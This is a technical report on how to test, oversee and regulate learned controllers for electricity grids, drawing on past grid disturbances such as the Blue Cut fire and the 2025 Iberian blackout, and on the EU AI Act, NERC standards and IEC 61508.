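Recent research on learned controllers for local grids has not yet put them into use. *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Congestion Management in Low-Voltage Grids* (2026) used the layout of a real grid but invented the operating conditions. *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) designed controllers for a microgrid at the University of California, San Diego, and tested them in simulation. Sandia National Laboratories in the United States connected an AI voltage controller to real hardware and delayed its messages to check it before field use. Owners of batteries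 and private microgrids may use learned controllers without publishing anything, so a lack of reports is weak evidence that none are running.

### What months of use can show

Only operation on a real grid exposes a controller to all the actual delays, forecast errors and operators' habits. Engineers can learn within a few months whether the data link is reliable, how often operators accept the controller's advice, how much wear its actions cause and how much money they save. They can also count near misses, such as overloads or handovers to the fallback. Near misses happen more often than blackouts, so engineers can spot a rising trend sooner.

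Rare failures are much harder to rule out. By the rule of three, six months without a failure show only that the controller fails on less than about 1.6% of days, or one day in 61. Three years without a failure would lower that bound to about one failure a year, if the days were independent.

The bigger problem is that the dangerous situation may never come up. Suppose that a storm severe enough to defeat a controller strikes once every five years on average, and that the controller fails every time. The chance that a six-month trial contains no such storm is

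e^(−0.5/5) ≈ 0.90.

Nine out of ten such trials would therefore give a perfect record to a controller that always fails in a severe storm. Even a three-year trial would have a 55% chance of including no such storm. If the controller did survive one such storm, the result would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to 95% in severe storms.

The record is even harder to interpret when the software only advises, because operators may quietly reject its worst suggestions. Good grid performance then reflects both the operator and the software, and is weak evidence of how the software would perform alone. Before giving a tool authority to act, engineers should work out what would have happened if the operator had accepted each rejected suggestion.

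### Human approval as a safeguard

How much approval reduces the risk can be expressed simply. If a controller makes a dangerous proposal with probability p, and the operator catches such a proposal with probability d, the remaining risk is

p × (1 − d).

If one in 1,000 of the controller's proposals is dangerous and the operator catches 90% of the dangerous ones, one in 10,000 proposals is dangerous and gets approved. An operator who approves everything doesn't reduce the risk, but the company may still hold that person accountable.

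The value of d depends on how much time operators have. TenneT's operators work on the next day's plan the evening before and have already discussed the plans on the shortlist, so their approval is probably a real safeguard. In real time, operators may have ten minutes to respond to an overload, which is enough to simulate a suggestion but not to investigate much further. In emergency load shedding, a person can do little more than press a button.

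A controller that proposes a setting every five minutes makes 288 proposals a day. Reviewing each one for a minute would take almost five hours, most of it spent confirming sensible settings. People find it hard to stay alert for a rare mistake while doing this. The US Department of Energy says its Genesis Mission aims to use AI to make grid decisions up to 20 to 100 times faster. If that applied to control room decisions, reviewers would have even less time for each one.

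An operator reviewing a controller's proposals, like an automatic guard, needs some information that the controller lacks. The operators who explained why they would refuse certain layouts clearly had such information, since engineers could turn their reasons into new constraints. But an operator who relied on the same wrong wind forecast as the controller could approve some of the harmful actions in Fuxjäger and colleagues' test. Testing each proposal against several possible forecasts would help more than asking a second person to review it using the same forecast.

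Companies can measure d directly by mixing known bad proposals into sessions on a training simulator, with realistic deadlines, and counting how many the operators reject. If operators caught 29 out of 29, the company could be 95% confident that they catch at least 90% of proposals of that kind. This is far cheaper than running 30,000 simulated days, but operators who expect bad proposals will be more alert than on an ordinary night shift. AI4REALNET's test protocols cover workload and trust, but high trust doesn't show that operators catch errors, and it could make them less likely to question a bad proposal.

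For decisions that leave no time for review, operators and engineers can agree in advance on safe limits for the controller. These limits specify which devices it may use, how far it may move them and when the fallback must take over. A runtime shield can then enforce them in milliseconds.

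## Failures on record

Control-room trials have been too few and too short to reveal rare failures, and no public report appears to describe a grid disturbance that a learned controller caused or made worse. However, official reports describe in detail events in which conventional automatic controls behaved differently from their models. These events show what simulators tend to leave out.

### The search for failures of learned controllers

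The AI Incident Database, which collects harms and near harms from AI systems in use, added 148 incidents between May and July 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). Keyword searches of such databases and of the news turn up no incident involving a learned grid controller, although they could miss an entry that describes the software differently.

The OECD's AI incident monitor has entries about power grids. A typical one, *AI Data Center Power Surge Threatens US Grid Stability and Consumer Costs* (2026), concerns the electricity that data centres use, not AI control of the grid. AI CERTs, a company that sells AI training, reports that industry audits show no public case of an AI agent issuing destructive grid commands, but a company blog is weak support for such a broad claim.

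The lack of recorded failures is weak evidence that these controllers are safe, mainly because few of them act on their own. Swissgrid's tool for buying balancing energy has been fully in operation for about a year and a half. Even if it has never caused a disturbance, the true rate could be as high as two a year at 95% confidence, by the rule of three. When software only advises operators, the suggestions they reject may never become public.

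Investigators may also not record what software was running. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) found that the reports then available on the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal did not document which decision-support tools the Spanish control room had, or how they performed. If ten past disturbances had involved a learned controller, and each controller's involvement had a 10% chance of becoming public, there would still be about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of finding none on record.

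### Solar plants and the Blue Cut fire

On the morning of 16 August 2016, a wildfire in southern California reached a group of major transmission lines. It caused 15 short circuits that day, and protection cleared all of them normally. Four of them nevertheless made solar plants reduce their output, although no plant had lost its connection to the grid. NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) traces the largest loss, 1,178 MW at 11:45 a.m., to three responses by the plants' inverters:

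- About 700 MW tripped because inverters measured a frequency below 57 Hz. The grid's frequency never fell below 59.867 Hz.
- About 450 MW stopped because the voltage had dropped below 0.9 per unit. These inverters stayed connected and returned to full output over about two minutes.
- About 100 MW tripped on another protection setting, for reasons the manufacturers had not yet found.

The short circuit caused the false frequency reading by distorting the voltage waveform and shifting it in time. At 60 Hz, one cycle lasts 16.7 milliseconds. If a fault delays the waveform by 20 degrees, that cycle lasts 17.6 milliseconds, and a controller that calculates frequency from it alone gets 56.8 Hz. The inverters disconnected after only 10 milliseconds below the threshold, before the reading could return to normal.

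The manufacturers had chosen this setting partly because of how they read a NERC standard. Its table listed "instantaneous trip" at 57 Hz and below, which they took as a requirement to disconnect. NERC had meant that plants were allowed to disconnect at those frequencies if they needed to protect their equipment.

After the fire, engineers simulated a short circuit on one of the lines, using a case with high solar output and giving every solar plant the same worst-case voltage settings. Low voltage temporarily stopped 4,013 MW of solar power in the simulation. But the program could not represent the false frequency readings, so even with the pessimistic voltage settings it showed none of the trips that had caused the largest part of the real loss.

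The missing failure was also fairly common. Four of the 15 faults that day led to a loss of solar power, and the local utility and grid operator identified 11 such events between August 2016 and May 2017. If each fault has a 4 in 15 chance of causing a loss, ten independent faults have a 96% chance of causing at least one, so a few dozen tests in an adequate simulator would have been enough to reveal the problem.

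An adequate simulator would have had to compute the waveform itself, as EMT simulators do, and include the inverters' actual method of measuring frequency and their 10-millisecond setting. Manufacturers could also have tested real inverters before the fire by playing a recording of any similar fault into them. They later ran this test with recordings of the actual fault, and one inverter model measured a frequency very close to 57 Hz.

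The manufacturer of the inverters that had misread the frequency agreed to delay low-frequency trips by five seconds and high-frequency trips by two seconds. NERC also sent plant owners an alert about inverter settings, as ESIG's *The Bluecut Fire and the Inadvertent Loss of 1200 MW of Solar* describes. The low-voltage response was harder to change. One manufacturer estimated that 40% of its installed inverters would need major modification or replacement to keep supplying current when voltage fell below 0.9 per unit.

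### Odessa and later disturbances

Solar plants continued to cut their output after ordinary faults. NERC's *900 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2018) covers another California wildfire, and its *April and May 2018 Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbances Report* covers two more events in the state. The same problem occurred near Odessa, Texas, in 2021. By 2024 it also involved wind farms and batteries, according to WECC's *Inverter Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection*.

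| Disturbance | Region | Generation lost |
|---|---|---|
| Blue Cut fire, August 2016 | Southern California | 1,178 MW |
| Canyon 2 fire, October 2017 | Southern California | About 900 MW |
| Odessa, May 2021 | Texas | More than 1,100 MW |
| Vincent, March 2024 | Western North America | 1,046 MW |
| Red Butte, May 2024 | Western North America | 532 MW |
| Windhub, May 2024 | Western North America | 698 MW |

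*Solar inverter reactions to forest fires analyzed* (pv magazine USA, 2022) describes how the Odessa disturbance began with a short circuit at a gas-fired power plant's transformer. Protection cleared the fault normally, but it affected solar plants up to 200 miles away, according to NERC (2021). A stress test would miss this if it let a fault disconnect only the equipment beside it, as would an N-1 check that assumes everything else keeps running. To reproduce the event, the simulator would need the voltage and frequency settings of every large solar plant in the region, and possibly the waveform detail that the Blue Cut case required.

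These events also show that faults in equipment and models can remain after an explanation is published. Nearly seven years after Blue Cut, NERC's *2023 Southwest UT Disturbance Report* still called for the industry to act proactively. Anyone testing a learned controller should therefore check that the simulator can reproduce known disturbances before relying on it to find new ones.

### The Iberian blackout

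On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power in Europe's most severe blackout for more than 20 years. It was also the first there to result from excessive voltage. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission system operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the findings, and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* give the sequence:

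1. Between 12:03 and 12:22, the grid went through two periods of oscillation. Operators damped them by reconnecting lines and reducing exports, which also raised the voltage.
2. From 12:32:00, large renewable plants in Spain reduced their output by about 500 MW. They had been absorbing reactive power, which holds voltage down, in fixed proportion to their output. They now absorbed less, and the voltage rose further.
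3. At 12:32:57, overvoltage protection disconnected a transformer near Granada, along with 355 MW of generation.
4. Between 12:33:16 and 12:33:18, another 1,655 MW disconnected in several provinces. Each loss removed more reactive power absorption and pushed the voltage higher.
5. By 12:33:21, Spain and Portugal had fallen out of step with the rest of Europe, and their alternating-current connections to France and Morocco had opened.

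Including the earlier reductions, the grid lost more than 2.5 GW of generation in about 78 seconds. The collapse then cut off 25,638 MW of demand in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. The publication also reports that the operators' calculations had shown the grid to be N-1 secure that morning.

*The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) cites the panel's finding that just before the first large trip, when the Granada transformer disconnected, the voltage on its 400 kV side was 417.9 kV, within the European limit of 420 kV. The protection measured the 220 kV side, where the transformer's fixed setting made the voltage higher relative to its nominal value. A simulator that checked only the 400 kV grid would have reported no violation.

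Other parts of the grid also differed from what its rules implied. At least ten generator trips violated the requirements, some because protection settings were too low or had no time delay. Several conventional power plants gave less voltage support than they should have. Operators could not monitor most rooftop solar systems, many of which disconnected. Even after the event, the panel's steady-state models reproduced only 3 to 4 kV of the 16 to 17 kV voltage rise at Granada.

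Albustami and Taha built a more detailed simulation, using a 2,000-bus grid with protected renewable plants, to find out which conditions the collapse required. They removed or changed one feature at a time:

| Version of the model | Large renewable plants tripped before separation | Time until the area separated |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 16 (3,209 MW) | 19 seconds |
| No overvoltage protection at the plants | None | 84 seconds |
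| Tripped plants' reactive absorption kept in place | 6 (1,782 MW) | 55 seconds |
| Plants adjust reactive power to control voltage | None | Did not separate in 100 seconds |
| No small solar systems | 26 (5,189 MW) | 21 seconds |

When the simulation left out the plants' overvoltage protection, the simulated area held together for over a minute longer and then survived on its own. A tester using that version could have concluded that the grid would avoid a total blackout. Leaving out the small solar systems changed the timing much less, so a simulator can give a useful warning without including every detail.

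This simulation is good evidence about the mechanism but weaker evidence that anyone would have foreseen the blackout, because Albustami and Taha knew what they were trying to reproduce. They added a large surplus of reactive power, weakened the connection to the neighbouring grid and placed one plant close to its voltage limit. The simulated voltage also rose more slowly than the real voltage, and the first plant to trip was near Seville instead of Granada.

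They also tested a faster screening method that predicts which relays will trip after an event. In the stressed grid, just before the voltage rise, 33 of 74 possible events led to further trips in the full simulation. The method flagged all 33, along with 11 events that caused no further trips, in under four minutes. A transmission system operator could run this check routinely, but only if it had the plants' relay settings or reliable bounds on them.

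Choosing the right scenarios would have mattered as much as modeling the physics accurately. The blackout happened on a mild, sunny spring day, when lightly loaded lines tend to raise voltage. A tester who concentrated on winter peaks and overloaded lines would probably have missed those conditions.

Grid2Op could not have shown this failure, because it handles voltage itself. An agent trained there could learn that reconnecting a line relieves the others without learning that it may push voltage too high. EPRI counted more than 100 manual switching actions affecting voltage in Spain that morning. It also noted that operators' analysis tools typically run every five or ten minutes, so rapid switching can outpace them. An automatic agent could switch even faster, so checking the combined effect of several actions becomes more important. The power companies Iberdrola and Endesa sponsored EPRI's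 review, so its criticism of how operators ran the grid deserves some caution.

Emergency load shedding would need different tests too. Spain and Portugal's automatic schemes worked as designed, but their designers had mainly prepared for a shortage of generation. Disconnecting customers can make excessive voltage worse. A learned load-shedding agent trained only on low-voltage emergencies would probably also be unsuited to high-voltage ones.

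The panel recommended that renewable plants control voltage actively, that operators automate the equipment they had been switching by hand, and that Spain keep its 400 kV grid between 380 and 420 kV. It also recommended that grid operators verify protection settings and investigate unexpected trips that happen on ordinary days. These recommendations are voluntary. In the panel's simulations, adding more rotating generators would not by itself have kept the Iberian grid synchronized with the rest of Europe.

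### Equipment that acts between decisions

Another European disturbance more closely resembles the task researchers give line-switching agents. On 4 July 2025, a broken wire tripped a 400 kV line in the Czech Republic. ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) found that generation in one part of the grid then fell unexpectedly, which increased the overloads on the remaining lines a couple of minutes after the first fault.

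The benchmark opponents disconnect lines but do not usually make a power plant reduce its output in response. A tester could add this without complicated physics, since a steady-state simulator can represent both the lost line and the lost generation. Timing is harder to handle, because an agent that decides every five minutes might have acted on the line trip but had no chance to respond to the fall in generation before the overloads grew. The simulator would need shorter steps and a model of how power plants can depart from their schedules.

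Large customers can cause a similar problem in the opposite direction. McLaughlin (2026) reported in *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid* that a sudden loss of demand in northern Virginia on 22 July 2026 disturbed voltages as far away as Chicago. The cause was unknown that day. *A Downed Power Line Revealed a Growing Problem with AI Data Centres* (Syzov, 2026, in Ukrainian) reported that a failed line had prompted data centres to switch to backup power. About 3.1 GW of demand disappeared within roughly 30 seconds. Nobody lost power, but the grid took another 11 minutes to settle.

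Most training simulators replay recorded demand, which doesn't change in response to events on the grid. To reproduce the Virginia event, a tester would need to know the voltage at which each data centre disconnects, how long it waits and when it returns. Without those settings in the simulator, a learned controller could prepare for a power shortage after a line trip and face a three-gigawatt surplus instead.

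### Forecasts in extreme cold

A controller can also make a bad decision because its forecast is wrong. During Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022, demand in parts of the eastern United States rose above forecasts while many power plants failed in the cold. Some utilities had to cut power to customers in rotation.

Utilities have used neural networks to forecast demand for decades, and few people would report a bad forecast as an AI incident, so forecasting is a likely place for a machine-learning failure to go unnoticed. The poor demand forecasts during Winter Storm Elliott should not count as such a failure without evidence that learned models produced them and that simpler methods would have done better.

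Any forecasting method can fail when it has few examples of extreme weather. Suppose a model has data only down to −5 °C, and in those data each further degree of cold adds 1 GW of demand. Below −5 °C, backup heaters switch on and each degree adds 1.5 GW. At −15 °C, the model would predict 10 GW more demand than at −5 °C, when the true increase is 15 GW. If the cold also disables 5 GW of power plants, the shortfall is 10 GW.

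A stress test could catch this if the same simulated temperature affected demand, power plants and fuel supplies. When testers replay a past storm, they should give the controller the forecast that operators had at the time, rather than the demand recorded later, which the controller could not have known in advance.

### How far the comparison with learned controllers holds

The Blue Cut inverters acted on false measurements, as agents do in perturbation tests, but the cause was a single physical fault rather than an attacker. The fault distorted readings at many plants at once, and inverters with the same settings responded in the same way. Learned controllers could fail similarly if a manufacturer installed one policy in thousands of batteries, because a shared weakness could turn a small fault into a large loss of power.

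A detail missing from the simulator could also do more harm to a learned controller than to a conventional one, because developers use simulators to train learned controllers as well as test them. Engineers can design a conventional overvoltage relay from the equipment's limits, even if their grid model is poor. An RL agent whose simulator has no such relays might learn to operate close to the voltage at which they trip, and then pass its tests in the same simulator.

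The two kinds of controller also differ in how they can be corrected. Once engineers found the 10-millisecond frequency setting, they could lengthen it and predict most of the effects. A neural network usually has no single setting that would correct such a mistake, and retraining it may change its behaviour in other situations. But an operator could immediately switch off one learned controller in a control room, while plant owners had to change thousands of inverters across many sites.

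The official reports can't be used to calculate a failure rate for learned controllers, or even for conventional ones, because investigators study events in which something went wrong and don't count the many faults that controls handled as expected. Most of the controls in these events acted within seconds at individual plants, whereas most agents in the benchmarks make slower decisions about a whole grid.

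The reports are more useful as a source of test cases. A tester could start an agent in the conditions before the Iberian blackout, include the plants' real protection settings, and check whether the agent's actions made the outcome better or worse than doing nothing. The Iberian panel recommended that European operators save a common snapshot of their grid models immediately after every major event, which would make such tests much easier to build.

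## What regulators and standards accept as evidence

No regulator appears to have published a maximum failure rate for learned grid controllers. Regulators in Europe and North America mostly ask who is responsible for the grid, how the developer tested the software and what happens when it fails. The developer or the transmission system operator has to decide how much testing is enough.

The most detailed law is the EU's AI Act of 2024. Lawmakers amended it in July 2026, before its main requirements for grid software took effect.

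### When the EU treats grid software as high-risk

Most of the Act's duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. Annex III, a list of sensitive uses, includes AI intended as a safety component in the supply of electricity. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the European Commission's draft guidelines treat such a system as high-risk only if a national government has designated the company using it as a "critical entity". The same software could therefore be high-risk at one company and not at another. Owners of home batteries would not be critical entities, even if thousands of the batteries ran the same policy.

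The European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), rewrote the definition of a safety component. The definition now covers any component meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and any component whose failure would endanger them. Software that only optimises performance, improves efficiency or automates a task does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

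A program that looks for the cheapest redispatch is an optimisation tool, but it would still be a safety component if a bad choice could cut power to a hospital. Stress tests can help determine whether a controller is a safety component, because they show how much harm its worst actions could do.

*Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, an explanatory passage in the original Act reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, describes safety components as "not necessary in order for the system to function". That fits an alarm or a backup, but read literally, it would exclude a controller that the grid depends on every minute, even though its failure would matter more. The amended definition has no such limit and should carry more weight, since recitals explain the law but do not create duties.

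The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives draft examples for electricity, but none is a controller that acts on the grid itself. In this table, the last three rows are inferences from the amended definition:

| Software | High-risk? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Detects anomalies to support decisions on grid stability or shutdown | Yes | Draft example |
| Warns operators of a coming outage, as one precaution among several | No | Draft example |
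| Forecasts demand or imbalances | No | Draft example |
| Sheds load in an emergency without approval | Probably | Its purpose is to limit harm |
| Switches lines without approval | Probably, if an error could cause a blackout | Its failure could endanger people |
| Suggests switching plans for the next day | Probably not | Operators and other checks stand between it and the grid |

The draft examples are hard to reconcile. In one, anomaly detection is high-risk when it supports decisions about critical functions, but in another it is exempt when an operator checks the anomalies. In a third, imbalance forecasts are exempt even though a wrong one could affect grid stability. The law firm Cuatrecasas notes that under the draft guidelines, human involvement does not rule out a high-risk classification, because classification depends on the system's intended purpose. Calling a controller "advisory"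 is therefore not enough to exempt it.

The Florence School of Regulation's *The AI Act in the electricity sector* reports that critics consider the category too narrow and that final guidelines are expected by the end of 2026.

### What the developer has to show

Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. For a learned controller, this would mean roughly the following:

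- The developer must state the system's accuracy, and how it was measured, in the instructions for use. Survival time or the share of episodes completed would be natural measures.
- The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, if necessary with the help of a backup. Tests with missing measurements, and tests of the fallback, would provide evidence.
- The developer must guard against attacks, including "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". Random errors would be a weak test of this, for the reasons given earlier.

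Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires developers to test against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" that they set in advance and that suit the system's purpose, but it gives no numbers. This stops a developer from choosing the pass mark after seeing the results, but two developers could still set different thresholds, such as one failure in 100 weeks and one failure in 10,000 days.

An outside body doesn't have to approve the choice either. Before selling or using a high-risk system, the developer must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. Under Annex III, outside assessors, called notified bodies, have a role only for biometric systems, such as facial recognition. For electricity, developers check their own documentation and quality management, then sign a declaration, though the authorities can investigate later.

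Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, should eventually reduce this freedom. The law presumes that a system built to these standards complies with its requirements. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first such standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. A quality management standard can require a company to document its stress tests, but it is little help in deciding how many failure-free days are enough.

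### Where ISO/IEC 24029-2 fits poorly

ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard on the robustness of neural networks, covers formal methods, which try to prove properties of a network instead of sampling its behaviour. The INESC TEC study that tested a Grid2Op agent with false measurements, *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025), finds that the standard mainly suits classification and regression and lacks measures of performance.

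Stability means that the output stays the same when the input changes slightly. This makes sense for a network that labels a grid state safe or unsafe, since a small measurement error should not change the label. It suits an agent less well, because an agent may have several equally good ways to relieve an overloaded line and can switch between them without harm. An agent that never acts would be perfectly stable and could still let the grid collapse.

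Reachability concerns whether the system can end up in a forbidden state, which is much closer to what a grid operator needs to know. Tjhay and colleagues link it to the number of steps before the grid fails. But simulated episodes are only a sample of the conditions the grid could face. Proving that no permitted disturbance leads to a blackout would require closed-loop verification, which nobody has yet achieved for a large grid with line switching.

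*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues more broadly that accuracy, consistency and robustness are poor measures of an autonomous agent's performance, although robustness comes closest. It also argues that the Act assumes risks stay fairly stable after release. The paper is mainly concerned with general-purpose agents that use outside tools. A grid policy with learning switched off is closer to the systems lawmakers had in mind, but the grid around it still changes.

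### When the EU duties apply

The amendments moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws has until 2 August 2028.

A system already in service when the rules start to apply to it is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If one unit of a model is already on the market by the start date, the exemption also covers later units with the same design. This gives companies a reason to install a controller before December 2027 and then avoid changing it, even if changes on the grid make retraining advisable.

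The AI Act exempts testing before release unless it takes place "in real world conditions", as shown in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act. Simulator and laboratory tests are therefore exempt, but trials on a live grid are not. Trials in shadow mode may not be exempt either, because they use live data.

Article 60 limits real-world tests of high-risk systems outside special supervised programmes to six months, extendable once by six months. By the rule of three, a year without a failure would show only that the controller fails on less than about 0.8% of days. The article also requires that people can reverse or disregard the system's decisions. An operator can ignore a suggested switching plan, but reconnecting customers after a mistaken load-shedding command doesn't undo the outage. Most evidence about rare failures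 will therefore have to come from simulation.

### Existing rules in North America

In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves reliability standards that NERC writes, and grid companies must follow them. FERC has dealt with the connection of AI data centres, but it does not appear to have set requirements for AI that controls the grid. Several existing standards apply whether the controller is a neural network or a few lines of conventional code:

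| Standard | What it requires | What it would mean for a learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| PER-003 | Certified people in real-time operating posts | Software can't replace the responsible operator |
| TOP-001 | Operators keep the grid reliable and assess its state at least every 30 minutes | An agent that decides every five minutes could act six times between assessments |
| CIP-010 | Operators authorise and record changes to important control systems | A new version would probably need approval, mainly for its effect on security |
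| MOD-033 | Planners compare their grid models with actual behaviour at least every two years | The results would show how far to trust a simulator built from the same model |
| TPL-008 | Planners study extreme heat and cold at least every five years | The studies could supply stress-test scenarios |

The last standard requires planners to consider at least 40 years of temperature data and choose a heat event and a cold event from among the 20 most extreme. A developer could run an agent through the same events, though a future storm may be worse than any in 40 years of records. The standard governs planning years ahead, so passing its studies is weak evidence of how an agent would act minute by minute.

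The closest thing to an approval procedure for an automatic controller is PRC-012, which covers "remedial action schemes". These schemes detect preset conditions on the grid and respond automatically, for example by disconnecting a generator when a certain line trips. Before using a scheme, its owner must describe it to a reliability coordinator, the organisation that oversees a wide area of the grid, and get approval. The coordinator normally has four months to review the scheme, including what would happen if it failed or acted when it should not. Planners then re-evaluate the scheme at least every five years.

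A learned controller that sheds load or switches lines does much the same job as a remedial action scheme. But NERC defines these schemes as responding to "predetermined" conditions, and nobody lists in advance every condition that would make a neural network act. A reviewer can work out when an ordinary scheme will operate by reading its logic, but would have to rely on stress tests for a learned controller. PRC-012 does not specify how many scenarios those tests should include.

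Official statements about AI are more general. NERC's *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* answered the Department of Energy's questions about how AI could improve reliability and operations, and focused on potential benefits. The department asked those questions under a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The department's 2024 risk assessment for energy infrastructure distinguished accidental failures of AI, attacks on AI, attackers' use of AI, and tampering in the software supply chain. The list is useful for deciding what a test should cover, but it doesn't specify what counts as passing.

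*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from ERCOT, which runs the Texas grid, describes machine learning in real-time operation as decision support that gives operators information and recommendations. This leaves the operator responsible, as the NERC standards require.

### Guidance in Britain, China and elsewhere

Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, published guidance on the ethical use of AI in 2025. Ofgem asks energy companies to match their precautions to the risk and to make someone accountable for each system. The guidance describes good practice and adds no new legal duties, but a company that ignored it could still break its existing licence conditions if its AI disrupted supply.

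In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Britain and several other countries issued joint guidance on AI in operational technology (the computers that control physical equipment). The agencies advise companies to use AI only where its benefits justify the added risk, to test it before it reaches live equipment, to keep people in charge and to provide a way to fail safely. They particularly caution against letting language models make safety decisions. Because the guidance covers factories and water plants as well as grids, it doesn't specify which outages to simulate.

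In September 2025, China's economic planning and energy agencies issued a plan to promote wider use of AI in the energy sector, including in grid operation. The plan sets targets for specialised models and demonstration projects by 2027, but it is not an approval standard and gives no maximum failure rate.

### How inverters and relays win approval

Grid companies already let automatic devices act without asking a person. A new model of inverter typically has to pass three kinds of check:

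1. In a type test, a laboratory applies a range of voltages and frequencies to one or a few units and records how they respond. The result then covers other units of the same design.
2. The manufacturer or plant owner supplies a simulation model and shows that it matches measurements from the real device.
3. In commissioning tests, engineers check the settings, wiring and response of the equipment on site.

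The EU's 2016 rules for connecting generators also grant permission in stages. A large plant first gets an interim notification, which lets it run for a limited time while its owner completes the tests. It then gets a final notification.

Engineers could reuse the second and third checks for learned controllers with few changes. They can compare the simulator with recorded events and confirm on site that measurements arrive and commands take effect.

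Type testing is harder to apply to learned controllers. A simple overvoltage relay has one measurement, a threshold and a time delay, so a few dozen tests can cover almost everything it might do. For an agent with 400 measurements, testing every combination of one high and one low value per measurement would take 2⁴⁰⁰, or about 10¹²⁰, tests. An inverter's test result is also useful in thousands of places because the device does much the same job in each, whereas an agent trained to switch lines on one particular grid may be the only unit of its type, and that grid keeps changing.

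Approval processes have also missed problems in conventional devices. During the Blue Cut fire, inverters misread a distorted waveform, an error their approval process had not revealed. A type test can miss an important input even for a device with a few settings, so testers should expect to miss more with a learned controller.

### Approval after retraining

After retraining a neural network, engineers have no obvious group of tests they can safely skip, whereas a manufacturer's change to one inverter setting lets them repeat only the tests it affects.

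The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". For systems that keep learning, it exempts changes that the developer planned and documented in the first assessment. A developer might describe a monthly retraining procedure in advance, with fixed data sources, tests and pass marks. It is unclear whether this would be enough, since the developer would have planned the procedure but not the resulting behaviour. The European Union also has a separate code for AI that learns from its environment, which helps show whether a notified body is competent to assess such systems. The code makes little difference to most grid controllers because notified bodies do not assess Annex III electricity systems.

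The American rules for remedial action schemes are stricter as written. Any change to a scheme's logic, except to correct an existing error, counts as a functional modification and needs approval before use. If retraining counted as such a change and each review took four months, an operator could install at most three new versions a year.

Simulated tests are quick to repeat. If a simulator needs ten seconds for each simulated day, 100 processors can run 30,000 days in about 50 minutes. Shadow mode runs in real time, so a controller that engineers retrain every month cannot complete a six-month trial with a single version.

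Frequent retraining also gives bad versions more chances to pass. If a company submits 12 versions in a year, each bad enough to have only a 5% chance of passing, there is a 46% chance that at least one passes, even if each version is tested on new scenarios. Reusing scenarios would be worse, because developers would gradually tune the controller to them.

A sensible rule would be to repeat the full simulated test after every change to the network, using scenarios the developer has not seen, and then to limit the new version's authority for its first weeks. In an emergency, going back to the last approved version would usually be safer than installing a new one.

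### Fixed pass marks

A fixed pass mark is attractive mainly because developers can't adjust it to suit their product. Two companies would face the same requirement, and a regulator could check the result without judging a long argument.

Other industries have numerical limits on failure rates. IEC 61508, a widely used standard for safety-related electronics, defines four safety integrity levels. For a function that operates continuously, the lowest level requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, and the third requires fewer than one in ten million. By the rule of three, demonstrating the lowest level takes 300,000 hours without a failure, or about 34 years, and demonstrating the third takes about 3,400 years. The running example of one failure in 10,000 days would meet only the lowest level.

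For a function that operates less than once a year, as emergency load shedding might, the standard counts failures per demand instead. The second level requires fewer than one failure in 100 emergencies. About 300 independent simulated emergencies without a failure could support that claim, and a developer could easily run that many.

These calculations use numbers from IEC 61508 for a purpose the standard doesn't endorse. The standard uses them mainly for random hardware faults and relies on strict development methods to prevent software errors. According to *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act*, IEC 61508 seems mostly to forbid AI in safety-critical systems.

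A single number also doesn't show which scenarios were tested. A developer could pass by simulating 300 mild emergencies, or by using a simulator without the relays that caused the Iberian blackout to spread. A regulator that set a pass mark would therefore have to specify the simulator and the scenarios, and keep some of the scenarios secret. Both would have to be adapted to different grids.

### Case-by-case safety arguments

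A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. Regulators have long used safety cases for nuclear plants and railways. For a line-switching agent, the argument might go as follows:

1. The agent fails less often than a stated rate in simulation.
2. The simulator reproduces recorded disturbances on this grid, including the trips of nearby power plants.
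3. Known differences between the simulator and the grid would not raise the failure rate above a stated limit.
4. If the agent fails anyway, a tested fallback takes over before equipment overloads.

This format addresses the gap between simulation and reality, which a pass mark does not. It also lets a reviewer reject the whole case because of one weak step. For example, a million days without a failure would not be enough if the developer had no evidence for the second step.

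The weakness of a safety case is that the developer writes it and can choose favourable evidence. A British inquiry in 2009 found that the safety case for the RAF's Nimrod aircraft had missed serious dangers, including the probable cause of a fire that killed 14 people. A reviewer needs enough expertise, time and access to the simulator to look for what the developer left out. Few energy regulators are likely to have many staff who understand both grid protection and reinforcement learning.

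A regulator could combine the two approaches by setting a fixed pass mark for the first step, where counting works well, and requiring a reasoned case for the other steps.

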